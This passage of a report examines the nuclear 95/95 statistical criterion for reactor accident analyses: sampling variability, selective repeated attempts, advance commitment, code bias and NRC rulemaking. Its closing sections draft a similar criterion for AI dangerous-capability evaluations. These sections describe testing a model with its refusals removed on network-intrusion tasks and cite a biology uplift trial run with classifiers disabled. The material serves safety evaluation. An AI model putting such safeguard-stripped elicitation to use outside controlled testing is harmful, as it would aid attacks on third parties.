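| 124 | Third highest | 1,859 °F | 88 °F | 62 °F |
| 181 | Fifth highest | 1,839 °F | 68 °F | 46 °F |

About 5 percent of the bounds were too low at every sample size, which is what the criterion allows. Larger samples make these errors smaller but not rarer. By the binomial formula, the unluckiest 1 percent of analyses have more than 7.5 percent of outcomes above the bound with 59 runs, and more than 6.3 percent with 181. Shockling argues that the regulator and the operator should therefore both want more runs. The regulator gets smaller errors in the dangerous direction, and the operator is less likely to be restricted because of a needlessly high bound.

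A company that pays for extra runs may still get a higher bound. In Shockling's analyses, going from 59 to 124 runs lowered the bound by 62 °F on average but raised it more than 10 percent of the time. When an analyst keeps the first 59 runs and adds 65, the bound rises only if the three hottest of the 124 runs are all among the added ones, which has a 14 percent chance. Shockling notes that the bounds that rose had started near the low end of the range, so the increase was usually a useful correction.

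The spread for a single plant is probably smaller than in the table, because Shockling's population combines results from many plants with three or four cooling loops. Temperatures in that population have a standard deviation of 230 °F, compared with about 140 °F for the invented plant. If the hot tail had a similar shape, the invented plant's 59-run bound would have a standard deviation of roughly 60 °F.

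### What the highest of 59 runs usually covers

Most bounds are well above the 95th percentile because the method has to keep the risk of a bound falling below that percentile under 5 percent. The highest of 59 runs covers 98.3 percent of outcomes on average, and more than 98.8 percent in half of all analyses. The invented plant's bound of 2,012 °F would be 82 °F too high as an estimate of the 95th percentile.

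The same 59 runs also support other pairs of figures, such as 98 percent coverage with 70 percent confidence. All these pairs describe the same method correctly, though Pál and Makai object that having several leaves the result without a unique meaning. The choice of pair causes trouble only if the company makes it after seeing the results, and a regulator can avoid this by choosing one before the analysis begins.

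Hallee and Metzroth's table showing how far the bound typically exceeds the percentile has an error in one row. For a normal population, it puts the average 59-run bound at 2.313 standard deviations above the mean and gives this as the 99.97th percentile. The correct figure is the 98.96th percentile. The error is also visible from the next row, which gives a higher bound, 2.471, as the 99.32nd percentile. The other rows are correct.

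*Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU* (Hallee, 2019) contains the same misprint, so agreement between the two papers doesn't confirm the figure. If the figure were correct, the average bound would leave out 0.03 percent of a normal population, but it actually leaves out about 1 percent.

The corrected figure of 98.96 percent is the coverage of the average bound, and it is still higher than the average coverage of 98.3 percent. A few very hot maxima raise the average bound a great deal, but they can't raise the average coverage as much because no bound covers more than 100 percent.

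The averages look sound. Hallee obtained them by drawing 10,000 samples of each size from a normal distribution. Shockling's averages for 59, 124 and 181 runs are 2.30, 2.03 and 1.94 standard deviations above the mean, all within about 0.01 of Hallee's. The Westinghouse temperatures aren't normally distributed overall, but their upper tail is evidently close to that of a normal distribution.

### Whether an unstable bound is a flaw

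Pál and Makai consider the variation a serious weakness. They think repeating a safety analysis should give roughly the same limits, but that a bound set at the highest run often changes too much from one analysis to the next. They point out that if a regulator checks a company's work with a fresh analysis, half the time the regulator will find a smaller margin than the company did.

Their demonstration replaces the accident code with random numbers from a strongly skewed distribution whose 0.95 quantile is 27.7. The highest value in their first sample of 59 was about 45. They then drew 1,000 more samples of 59. The highest values in these samples ranged from 22 to 132, and 234 of them exceeded 45. In an earlier version with samples of 58, Pál and Makai counted 224.

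These counts are below half because the first sample happened to contain an unusually high value. A bound of 45 covers about 99.5 percent of that distribution, so a new sample of 59 has a 23 percent chance of exceeding it. Averaged over every possible first sample, the chance is one half, because if two analysts each make 59 runs, the hottest of the 118 is equally likely to come from either analyst.

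This is true of any continuous distribution, so asymmetry doesn't make a higher repeat more likely. But Pál and Makai wrote in 2005 that the method "simply fails" for some asymmetric distributions, because repeats often give a higher value. Their maxima ranged so widely because asymmetry can make the difference between the two bounds much larger.

The confidence statement holds despite the objection, because it concerns how often a bound reaches the 0.95 quantile, and two bounds can differ greatly and still both reach it. In the 1,000 repeats, 940 bounds were above the true quantile. The expected number was 952, and chance could explain the difference.

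A higher second bound is also weak evidence that the first was too low. A 59-run bound falls short of the required coverage in 4.8 percent of analyses. Among bounds that a repeat analysis exceeds, that share rises only to about 9.5 percent.

The instability matters more when the bound is close to the limit. Pál and Makai drew four samples of 100 values from their skewed distribution, and the highest values were 33, 38, 36 and 53. They note that if the limit were 40, only three of the four samples would show the system to be safe. Fewer than 1 percent of the distribution's values exceed 40, so the system easily meets the 95 percent requirement, and an analyst who drew the fourth sample would wrongly reject it.

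Pál and Makai's alternative, the sign test, doesn't remove this problem, because with 59 runs it gives the same verdict as comparing the highest result with the limit. If 1 percent of outcomes violate the limit, two independent 59-run sign tests will disagree about half the time. This instability is harder to see because the sign test doesn't produce a bound that changes between analyses.

More runs make the result more repeatable, which is one reason Hallee gives for using the fourth-highest of 153 runs in safety analyses of the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor in Idaho. The existing method uses 1,200 runs of a simpler code and assumes a normal distribution. That leaves an uncertainty of only about 3 percent in the standard deviation, but the newer three-dimensional code takes more computing time per run.

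### How often a plant passes

A company choosing between these tests should know how likely its plant is to pass each one. The table below gives these probabilities, calculated with the binomial formula and assuming one attempt at each test.

| Outcomes that violate the limit | 59 runs, no violations allowed | 93 runs, one allowed | 124 runs, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4.8 percent pass | 5.0 percent pass | 5.0 percent pass |
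| 2 percent | 30 percent | 44 percent | 55 percent |
| 1 percent | 55 percent | 76 percent | 87 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 74 percent | 92 percent | 98 percent |

All three tests are about equally strict for a plant right at the boundary, where 5 percent of outcomes violate the limit. They differ in how often they fail better plants. A plant with 1 percent of outcomes in violation is at one-fifth of the rate the criterion allows, yet it fails the 59-run test 45 percent of the time. Adding 65 runs and allowing two violations reduces the failure rate to 13 percent.

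Pál and Makai tried the 59-run test on an imaginary device with 2,500 possible states, 25 of which violate the limit. In 55 of 100 analyses, none of the 59 randomly chosen states violated the limit. They count these as 55 false reports that the device is safe. But the device should pass under the 95/95 criterion, since 99 percent of its states are within the limit. By that standard, the other 45 analyses are the mistaken ones, because the device would have failed them.

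Both readings are reasonable because they concern different questions. Pál and Makai want an analysis to find the rare dangerous states, and 59 runs are too few to do that reliably. Three of the 25 states violate the limit severely, and only 7 of the 100 analyses with 59 runs found one of them. With 458 runs per analysis, 44 did. A regulator who cares about severe violations in 1 percent of outcomes needs to require higher coverage, since even a correctly performed 95/95 analysis will often miss them.

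### What repeated attempts do to the risk

A company whose good plant fails has an obvious reason to try again with new random inputs. The trouble is that a bad plant benefits too. If 5 percent of outcomes violate the limit, the plant passes one 59-run test 4.8 percent of the time. If the company may make three attempts and submit any that passes, the chance rises to 14 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.95⁵⁹)³ = 0.139

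With ten attempts, the chance of at least one false pass is 39 percent. A passing analysis looks valid on its own, and its 59 results don't show how many other analyses the company discarded.

The same arithmetic applies to bounds. If a company does three analyses and reports the lowest of the three bounds, its confidence is 86 percent instead of 95. Reporting the highest bound would be safe, because that bound is the highest result of all 177 runs.

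Adding runs to a disappointing sample is a less obvious version of the same problem. Suppose the first 59 runs contain one violation, so the analyst adds 34 runs and applies the 93-run rule, which allows one. If there are now two violations, the analyst adds another 31 runs and applies the 124-run rule, which allows two. Each rule is valid if the analyst chose it at the start. But a company that moves from one rule to the next gives the boundary plant three chances to pass, and the plant passes 9.3 percent of the time, nearly twice the permitted risk. The increase is smaller than for three separate attempts because the earlier violations still count.

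A company can openly plan for repeated attempts if it makes each attempt stricter. Three attempts keep the total risk below 5 percent if each has 80 runs and allows no violations. Ten attempts need 103 runs each.

Putting the extra runs into one larger test would usually work better. Three attempts at the 59-run test take up to 177 runs, and a plant with 1 percent of outcomes in violation passes at least one of them 91 percent of the time. The same plant passes a single 181-run test that allows four violations 96 percent of the time. The boundary plant, with 5 percent of outcomes in violation, passes the larger test only 4.9 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the three attempts.

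### Committing to the analysis in advance

To guard against all this, the company would commit itself before the first run. It would write down the code version, the input distributions, the number of runs, either the rank of the result it will use as the bound or the number of violations it will allow, and what it will do if the plant fails the test. It would also promise to report every statistical analysis of the plant that it starts, including any it abandons.

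The company also needs to commit to its random inputs. A computer generates them from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the company records the seed, a reviewer can regenerate all the inputs and check that none are missing. But an analyst could still try fifty seeds and record only the one that gave the best result, so it is safer for the regulator to supply the seed after the company has submitted everything else.

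Keeping the seed also makes it easier to judge corrections to the code. The US threshold for a significant change is 50 °F. By a rough calculation, two independent 59-run bounds from Shockling's population would differ by more than that about seven times in ten, even with no change to the code. An analyst who reruns the corrected code with the original inputs sees the effect of the correction without this sampling noise.

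Some runs will crash, and the plan should state in advance how to count them. The best remedy is to fix the numerical problem and repeat the run with the same inputs. Replacing the run with a new draw is risky, since the hottest cases may be the most likely to crash. Suppose 5 percent of outcomes violate the limit, and half of the violating runs crash while no others do. An analyst who replaces every crashed run with a new draw would pass this plant 22 percent of the time instead of 4.8 percent.

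If the analyst can't repair a run, the cautious rule is to count it as a violation, or as hotter than all the completed runs. Under this rule, a single crash means the plant fails the 59-run test. A 124-run test allows two crashes because it uses the third-highest result as the bound. With two crashes, that result is the highest of the 122 completed runs, and it is still a valid 95/95 bound.

A plan also has to let a company whose plant fails the test lower the reactor's power or improve the pumps and then analyse the plant again. The changed plant has a new population of outcomes, so a new test is justified. But if the change hardly affects the temperature, the new test is in effect a second attempt at the old one. The company can use the original inputs to measure how much the change helped, then draw new ones for the test itself. Otherwise it could keep adjusting the design until it passed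 those particular 59 cases.

### What NRC reviewers required

Companies already make part of this commitment when the NRC approves a method. A company that uses an approved 124-run method can't switch to 59 runs because it dislikes the result. AREVA's revised large-break method has written guidelines for the plant model and for the inputs that vary from case to case, so the analyst has fewer choices to make once results come in.

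NRC reviewers went further for AURORA-B, Framatome's method for analysing disturbances in boiling water reactors, and specified when the company must repeat its full statistical analysis. After the first full analysis, Framatome may use simpler calculations with fixed pessimistic adjustments in later fuel cycles. According to Framatome's *AURORA-B* (2025), if a later 95/95 value differs from the one in the latest full analysis by more than one standard deviation, the company must redo the full analysis and work out new adjustments. Framatome has proposed replacing this test with another procedure for confirming that the adjustments are still pessimistic enough.

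The condition bases the decision to repeat the analysis on the size of the difference, which is worth copying. Favourable and unfavourable changes both trigger a repeat, so the company can't start over only when a change is unfavourable. But the condition is a much narrower safeguard than full advance commitment. It doesn't cover seeds or crashed runs, and it doesn't limit how many full analyses a company may make before submitting one.

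Regulators could check for that kind of selection using the effect that troubles Pál and Makai. If a company ran only one analysis and reported its bound, a new analysis of the same size by the regulator will give a higher bound half the time. If the company reported the lowest of ten bounds, the regulator's bound will be higher ten times out of eleven. One comparison proves little, but over twenty submissions the regulator would expect its bound to be higher about ten times if each company had run only one analysis, and about eighteen times if each had reported the lowest of ten.

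## Judging whether the computed bound holds for the reactor

The invented plant's bound of 2,012 °F concerns the temperatures that the code would calculate from the analyst's input distributions. The safety limit exists to protect a real core. Mendizábal Sanz relates the two in a simple equation:

Real temperature = calculated temperature + D

D is the model bias, the unknown difference between the real and calculated temperatures in the same accident. The 59 runs all come from the code, so they provide no information about D. Shockling therefore considers it a subjective judgement that a 95/95 result meets the rule's requirement for a high level of probability in the real plant.

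### Errors within the code

Some of a code's error varies from run to run. The code divides the plant into coarse cells and switches between formulas as the flow changes, so a tiny change in an input can noticeably shift the calculated peak temperature. Other errors push every run in the same direction.

Shockling tested both kinds on the Westinghouse population, which represented the real reactor and has a 95th percentile of 1,771 °F. Shockling added an error to each sampled result before choosing the bound. The table shows how often the bound still reached 1,771 °F.

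| Error added to each result | 59 runs | 124 runs | 181 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 percent | 94.9 percent | 94.8 percent |
| Random, standard deviation 30 °F | 94.9 percent | 94.8 percent | 94.6 percent |
| Random, standard deviation 80 °F | 96.9 percent | 97.4 percent | 97.8 percent |
| Random (30 °F), plus 30 °F too high | 97.8 percent | 98.5 percent | 99.0 percent |
| Random (30 °F), plus 80 °F too high | 99.7 percent | 99.9 percent | 99.9 percent |

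Random error can raise the confidence because the bound is one of the highest results, and added scatter tends to push the highest results up. Random error with a standard deviation of 80 °F raised the average 59-run bound from 1,921 to 1,952 °F. An upward bias raises every bound by the same amount.

Shockling concludes that a 95/95 result gives at least 95 percent confidence about the real system if the analyst has defined the accident and the input distributions well and the code has "only conservative biases". The last condition matters because none of the tests included a bias towards lower temperatures.

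The reassuring result for scatter also depends on its source. In Shockling's tests, the code adds noise to the real temperatures, so its results are more spread out than the real ones. But a code can also leave out variation that a real core would have. If the 80 °F of scatter were present in the reactor but missing from the code, the 59-run bound would reach the real 95th percentile in roughly 93 percent of analyses.

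A downward bias does far more harm. Suppose the code's result is 80 °F too low in every run, and Shockling's population again represents the reactor. The code's 95th percentile is then 1,691 °F, but the reactor's is still 1,771 °F. The average bound from 59 runs is 1,841 °F, which is high enough, but individual bounds vary so much that only about 75 percent of them reach 1,771 °F. That share falls to about 54 percent with 124 runs and about 40 percent with 181. An analyst who made many thousands of runs would almost always report a bound close to 1,691 °F, which covers only about 90 percent of real outcomes.

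More runs make the problem worse because they bring the bound closer to the code's percentile rather than the reactor's. A small sample usually overshoots the code's percentile, which happens to offset some of the bias. But the overshoot varies between analyses and is unrelated to the size of the bias, so it is no reason to prefer small samples. An analyst who knows about the 80 °F bias should add it to the bound. The invented plant's bound would then be 2,092 °F, still 108 °F below the limit. A computed bound of 2,150 °F, which would pass uncorrected, would rise to 2,230 °F and fail.

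### From the test facility to the plant

Engineers learn about D by simulating an experiment and comparing the results with measurements. Mendizábal Sanz works out what that comparison must show before a 95/95 analysis supports a claim about a real plant, and arrives at three conditions:

- The plant's analysis meets the 95/95 criterion.
- The method is not too optimistic about the experiment. For example, the analyst might have to show with 95 percent confidence that at least 5 percent of the temperatures it calculates for the experiment are above the measured one.
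- The method is at least as pessimistic about the plant as it is about the experiment.

The second condition is easy to meet, since about half of an unbiased code's results would be above the measurement. By the binomial formula, an analyst who simulated the experiment 59 times would need at least seven results above the measured temperature.

If all three conditions hold, the real temperature is below the code's 95th percentile and that percentile is below the limit, so the real temperature is below the limit. But the first two conditions each rest on a random sample, and each sample has a 5 percent chance of leading to a wrong conclusion. The guaranteed confidence in the conclusion about the real plant is therefore only 90 percent. Raising it to 95 percent would take, for example, 97.5 percent confidence in each of those two conditions.

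The third condition is the hardest to establish, because nobody has measured the temperature in a full-size plant during such an accident. In the CSAU team's work on bypass, the code's error changed direction between the small rigs and the full-scale tests. That change happened to go in the safe direction, but another error could change the other way. Mendizábal Sanz suggests adding a penalty to the plant analysis but not to the simulation of the experiment. This makes the condition more plausible, but someone still has to judge how large the penalty should be.

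Regulators don't explicitly require any particular margin between the real and the calculated temperature. According to Mendizábal Sanz, nuclear safety specialists have also paid little attention to validating whole methods, as opposed to the codes inside them.

### Wrong input distributions

Even a perfect code gives a misleading bound if the analyst draws its inputs from the wrong distributions. Suppose the invented plant's calculated temperatures are normally distributed, with a mean of 1,700 °F and a standard deviation of 140 °F, which puts the 0.95 quantile at 1,930 °F. Suppose also that the analyst has given one multiplier too narrow a range, and that the correct range would raise the standard deviation to 180 °F and the 0.95 quantile to 1,996 °F. The highest of the analyst's 59 runs would reach that correct quantile in only about 64 percent of analyses.

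One remedy is to widen the distributions of doubtful inputs in the direction that makes the accident worse. For a distribution estimated from a few measurements, Mendizábal Sanz suggests using the pessimistic edge of a confidence band around it. Another remedy is to infer the distributions systematically from experimental data, which is more objective than relying on expert judgement but also more complex.

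### Natural variation and ignorance

Some inputs vary from one accident to the next, such as the reactor's power when the pipe breaks. Others have a single value that nobody knows exactly, such as the right multiplier for a heat transfer formula. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. Further research can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

The usual method randomly varies both the plant conditions and the possible errors in the physics formulas in every run, so the 5 percent of outcomes above the 0.95 quantile can come from either source. Two plants could both just meet the 95 percent requirement for different reasons. At the first, engineers know the physics exactly, and one large break in twenty would happen under conditions that push the cladding over the limit. At the second, conditions hardly matter, but there is a 5 percent chance that a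 formula is wrong enough that every large break would push the cladding over the limit. If fifty plants rely on that formula, they are either all safe or all unsafe. A good experiment could show whether the formula is wrong, but reducing the risk at the first plant would require a change to its equipment or operation.

An analyst can separate lack of knowledge from natural variation by fixing the unknown quantities at one set of values, doing 59 runs in which only the naturally varying inputs change, and repeating the process with other values. Each set gives a separate temperature distribution. Doing this for 59 sets would take 3,481 runs, too many for most accident codes. Fixing the most important unknown quantities at their worst values takes fewer runs, and analysts already do this with the size and position of the break.

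Experts disagree about whether to represent ignorance with a probability distribution. Some think an analyst who knows little about an input should state only an interval for it. Others think probability is always suitable, and may give the input a uniform distribution. That is a stronger claim than an interval, because it treats every value in the range as equally likely.

### Why 5 percent can be tolerable

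Despite these gaps, a regulator may reasonably accept a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit. Mendizábal Sanz argues that the regulator can accept a modest margin at this point in exchange for larger margins elsewhere. The table multiplies invented frequencies along one sequence of events, assuming that the temperature stays within the limit if the safety equipment works.

| Event | Chance, given the events above | Frequency of the sequence so far |
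|---|---|---|
| A large pipe breaks | | Once in 10,000 reactor-years |
| Safety equipment fails as the analysis assumes | 1 in 10 | Once in 100,000 reactor-years |
| The cladding exceeds the limit | 1 in 20 | Once in 2 million reactor-years |
| The core loses the shape that water can cool | 1 in 5 | Once in 10 million reactor-years |
| The containment building fails and radioactive material escapes | 1 in 10 | Once in 100 million reactor-years |

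Because the 5 percent is only one factor in this product, errors in the code can raise the final frequency only so far. If the code were so wrong that the cladding exceeded the limit every time, the frequency would rise twentyfold, to once in 5 million reactor-years. Requiring 99 percent coverage would reduce the frequency to once in 500 million reactor-years, but the analysis would need 299 runs instead of 59.

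This argument is weakest when one cause produces several of the failures. An earthquake could break a pipe, disable the pumps and damage the containment building. If the pumps and containment both failed whenever a large break occurred, the final frequency would be once in a million reactor-years, a hundred times higher than in the table.

Some newer methods, known as extended BEPU, estimate how likely the safety systems are to fail instead of assuming the worst failure. The resulting percentage is more realistic, but a regulator who accepted 5 percent partly because the analysis assumed the worst failure would have to reconsider that figure.

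### Whether the limit protects the core

The calculation also assumes that cladding below the limits stays sound. That has become doubtful for high-burnup fuel, which has already produced a lot of energy. Over years in a reactor, cladding absorbs hydrogen from the surrounding water. Researchers found that this hydrogen can make the metal brittle after much less oxidation than the 17 percent the rule allows.

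In response to the concerns about the limits, NRC staff assessed each operating plant in 2011 and concluded that all of them were safe. They have updated that assessment every year. They also drafted a new rule, 50.46c, and sent the final draft to the agency's commissioners in March 2016. The commissioners sent it back to the staff in April 2024 without adopting it.

By then Ralph Meyer had raised a different problem in a 2022 petition, the escape of high-burnup fuel fragments through burst cladding. A hot rod can swell and burst while its cladding is still ductile, and Meyer argued that the limits on temperature and oxidation don't prevent this. He proposed replacing them with a limit on the share of rods that burst, 1 percent in a small break and 10 percent in a large one.

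The NRC denied the petition in July 2025 but accepted much of Meyer's argument. In *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025), it agreed that the limits guard against brittle failure, not bursting, and that existing analyses ignore escaping fuel, although it expects some fuel to escape in a real accident. Its studies predict that 1 to 3 percent of the core's fuel might escape during a large break at the burnups now allowed. The NRC considers this too little to threaten cooling on a large scale but acknowledges that higher burnups could do so.

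Meyer's proposed remedy was weaker than his criticism. The NRC found no technical basis for the figures of 1 and 10 percent, and no explanation of how limiting bursts would prevent brittle failure. Meyer had cited Germany as a precedent, but the German limits on burst rods are meant to contain radioactive material, and Germany also limits temperature and oxidation. Framatome added that a limit for the whole core makes little sense when only rods with high burnup can lose fuel this way.

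The NRC's formal reason for the denial was that it was already addressing the issue in a risk-informed rulemaking on more highly enriched fuel. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) shows that the agency later merged that rulemaking into its large licensing package.

A plant could keep its cladding below 2,200 °F with 99.9 percent coverage and still lose fuel through burst rods. The NRC bases its finding that the public has adequate protection on both the existing criteria and the staff's annual assessments, so citing only the 95/95 result leaves out part of the agency's case.

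### Comparing load with capacity

If the limit is uncertain, an analyst can give it a probability distribution too. Structural engineers do this when they compare the load on a beam with its strength. Idaho National Laboratory developed a similar approach for reactors, called risk-informed safety margin characterization. It estimates the probability that a load reaches the corresponding capacity, for example that the cladding temperature reaches the point at which the cladding fails.

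The invented plant's temperatures have a mean of 1,700 °F and a standard deviation of 140 °F. Suppose that fresh cladding fails at 2,400 °F on average, with a standard deviation of 100 °F. If both distributions are normal and independent, the chance of failure is about 1 in 40,000. If used cladding fails at 2,100 °F on average, with a standard deviation of 150 °F, the chance is about 1 in 40. A 95/95 comparison with a fixed limit of 2,200 °F would give the same result for fresh and used cladding.

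The approach allows for weak cladding and gives a probability that fits directly into a risk calculation like the one above. But that probability depends heavily on the tails of two distributions, where there are few data. Raising the standard deviation for fresh cladding from 100 to 150 °F makes failure more than ten times as likely.

The number of runs is also a problem. Without assumptions about the distributions, an analyst needs about 30,000 runs with no failures to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. *Quantifying Safety Margin Using the Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization (RISMC)* (2015) notes that there had been little work on how many simulations the method needs and proposes two ways to calculate a confidence interval for the failure probability.

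### Counting the rods that exceed the limit

In *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*, Kloos and Pointner (2016) propose keeping the fixed limit in German analyses but applying it to the calculated temperatures of all high-power rods, about 2,000 to 3,000 rods, or 5 percent of the core. The usual German analysis follows one imaginary rod with a deliberately pessimistic power distribution, and experts have disputed whether that rod gives the highest temperature in the core.

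It takes at least 59 runs to show at the 95/95 level that no rod exceeds 1200 °C. Each run must cover thousands of rods, so Kloos and Pointner consider this infeasible. Germany's reactor safety commission therefore formulated a slightly weaker criterion, which allows at most one rod above the limit. Kloos and Pointner calculate that nine runs are enough to meet it, provided no rod exceeds the limit in any of them.

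So few runs are enough only if the rods are assumed to behave independently. If 0.36 rods exceed the limit on average, there is about a 70 percent chance that none do and a 95 percent chance that at most one does. The analyst therefore only has to show that at least 70 percent of outcomes have no rod above the limit. Nine runs with no rod above the limit show this with 96 percent confidence, because 0.7 to the ninth power is about 0.04.

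The weaker criterion is sensible, since one hot rod among tens of thousands hardly affects the cooling of the core. The independence assumption is much harder to defend, because all the rods share the same pipe break and pumps, and the code uses the same formulas for all of them. Suppose unfavourable conditions push hundreds of rods over the limit together in 30 percent of outcomes, and no rod exceeds it otherwise. Then the core meets the weaker criterion of at most one rod over the limit in only 70 percent of outcomes, far short of 95, yet it would count as barely acceptable under the nine-run test. Without the independence assumption, the weaker criterion also needs at least 59 runs.

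### Separating code error from real variation

In *Statistical Foundation for Decision Making in Nuclear Safety–Related Problems* (2014), Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues criticise methods based on order statistics for assuming that simulated results are identical to those of a real reactor. Their Canadian method, extreme value statistics, treats the real and calculated values as two populations and uses data from the calculated values to set a bound for the real ones.

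Separating real variation from code error can lower the bound, because random code error makes the results look more variable than the reactor is. Suppose the invented plant's standard deviation of 140 °F combines real variation and independent code error, with standard deviations of 120 °F and 72 °F. The real 0.95 quantile is then about 1,897 °F, 33 °F below the quantile of the code's results. Sermer and colleagues applied their method to problems that included operating data from real reactors, and report substantially larger operating and safety margins than existing methods give.

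Those gains depend on knowing how much of the spread comes from the code. If the 72 °F were variation in the reactor, an analyst who removed it would put the quantile 33 °F too low. Removing the scatter also wouldn't correct a code that predicts temperatures 80 °F too low in every run, since that error doesn't affect the spread. The analyst would have to find that error by comparing the code with experiments.

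## Writing a confidence criterion for AI capability evaluations

A nuclear company preparing a 95/95 analysis knows in advance which temperature it has to calculate, what the limit is and roughly what reviewers will accept. A company that wants to show an AI model can't do something dangerous has to decide most of this itself. Current guidance encourages it to use statistics but mostly doesn't specify how strong the evidence should be.

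### Statistical confidence in current guidance

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*) covers developers of the most advanced models. A company that signs it must define measurable tiers for each serious risk, based on what a model can do. It may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. The margin must be "appropriate" and account for weak elicitation, meaning prompting, tools and effort that failed to bring out everything the model can do.

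The chapter doesn't specify the size of the margin or a confidence level. Its glossary lists ways to show that a result is accurate, including large samples, statistical significance and statistical power (the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size). A company may also state a risk estimate in words, such as "moderate". The company therefore decides how much proof is enough, even though it already bears the burden of proof.

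A company can also take a shortcut for a model that resembles one already found acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error", and the company must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, but neither margin is given a number.

Each company writes its acceptance criteria into its own safety framework, so a regulator has to look there to find what confidence the company requires. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirements on elicitation with what eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported about their tests. Good elicitation makes a test more realistic, but it doesn't determine how many trials the developer needs or what the result rules out.

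The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues voluntary guidance, released a draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors with results. In August, NIST announced another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), with comments open until October 6.

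Ten governments and blocs, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, also issued joint advice in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start and use power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough questions, but it doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

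An evaluator can follow advice of this kind and still not know whether a model passes. Suppose the model succeeds in 3 of 100 trials, and the evaluator reports a rate of 3 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.6 to 8.5 percent. Whether the model passes depends on whether a rate of 8.5 percent is tolerable, which can't be determined from the interval.

A limited search of preprints found no proposal to apply the nuclear 95/95 criterion to AI, so the criterion below is this report's own draft. No regulator or company has endorsed it.

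### The parts of the criterion

Suppose a company wants to release a model and has to show that the model wouldn't enable amateurs to break into the computer networks of small businesses. The draft criterion for this case has eight parts.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Capability | Helping a person take control of a small business's network from outside |
| Threshold | Full administrator control counts as a success |
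| Tasks | Simulated networks drawn at random from a large collection that an independent body maintains |
| Users | Adults who can program but have no security training, recruited at random from a defined pool |
| Elicitation | The model with its refusals removed, standard security tools, and the best instructions that experts found in a month of preparation |
| One trial | One user, one new network and up to 40 hours, however often the user starts again |
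| Coverage | 99.99 percent |
| Confidence | 95 percent |

The evaluator has to fix the threshold before seeing any results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial of AI help for laboratory novices, lowered the success threshold for one task to a fifth of its original value after the study had ended. The researchers didn't yet know which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favour one group, and they reported the change. In a pass-or-fail test of a single model, though, the evaluator usually knows which result would help the company. Changing the threshold afterwards would then be as harmful as waiting to see the runs before choosing which ranked temperature to use.

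The scope of the claim depends on how the criterion defines the tasks. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals are wider for accuracy on the population, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the population. Criminals won't restrict themselves to the networks in a test set, so the draft criterion concerns the wider population of networks, and the evaluator must draw the test networks at random from that population.

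Users also vary, and the evaluator can sample them. Attackers, however, choose their elicitation methods and will use the best one they can find, so the draft fixes elicitation at a strong level, much as nuclear analysts fix the pipe break at its worst position. The Code likewise requires companies to at least match the elicitation that misusers could manage. The coverage then refers to trials with strong elicitation and does not measure how often real users would reach that level.

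The definition of one trial is easy to get wrong. Developers sometimes report pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts solves it. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has a pass@5 rate of 4.9 percent. If ten users each make five attempts at one network, the evaluator has ten trials under the draft criterion, not fifty.

Repeated attempts at the same task may also add little information. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. On the set that used small tables of data, the models answered each question more consistently, and the differences between questions were larger, so an evaluator would learn less from repeating a table question than from asking a new one.

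### A bound on a score and a bound on a success rate

The criterion can take two forms. One applies the nuclear definition to a graded score, such as the percentage of an intrusion that the user completed. Y is now the score in one random trial instead of a temperature, and U(S) is still the bound calculated from the sample S. With coverage c, confidence γ and a limit L, the company must show that:

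Pr_S { Pr_Y [ Y ≤ U(S) ] ≥ c } ≥ γ, and U(S) < L

If the highest score in 59 independent trials is 45 and the limit is 60, the model passes at the 95/95 level.

As with temperatures, a confidence interval for the average can't replace this bound, because a model that averages 20 points might still reach 100 on one network in fifty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who study AI agents, similarly argues that accuracy alone is not a sufficient measure.

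The other form applies when each trial simply succeeds or fails. Let p be the chance that a random trial ends in success at the dangerous task, and V(S) an upper limit on p calculated from the sample. The company must show that:

Pr_S { p ≤ V(S) } ≥ γ, and V(S) ≤ 1 − c

With coverage of 99.99 percent, 1 − c is 1 in 10,000. Unlike in the nuclear case, a success here violates the limit, so a zero-failure test is one in which the AI model never succeeds.

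The success rate is the better basis for a decision about release, because success is the event the company wants to prevent. A limit of 60 points is useful only if partial scores track danger, and completing 60 percent of the steps may be harmless if the last step is the hard one. Scores are better for spotting a model that is getting close to success. In the laboratory trial, participants with AI help were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but they didn't complete the whole sequence more often.

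### The burden of proof in the novice trial

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public randomised trial of this kind, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

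The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed it. The difference was not statistically significant.

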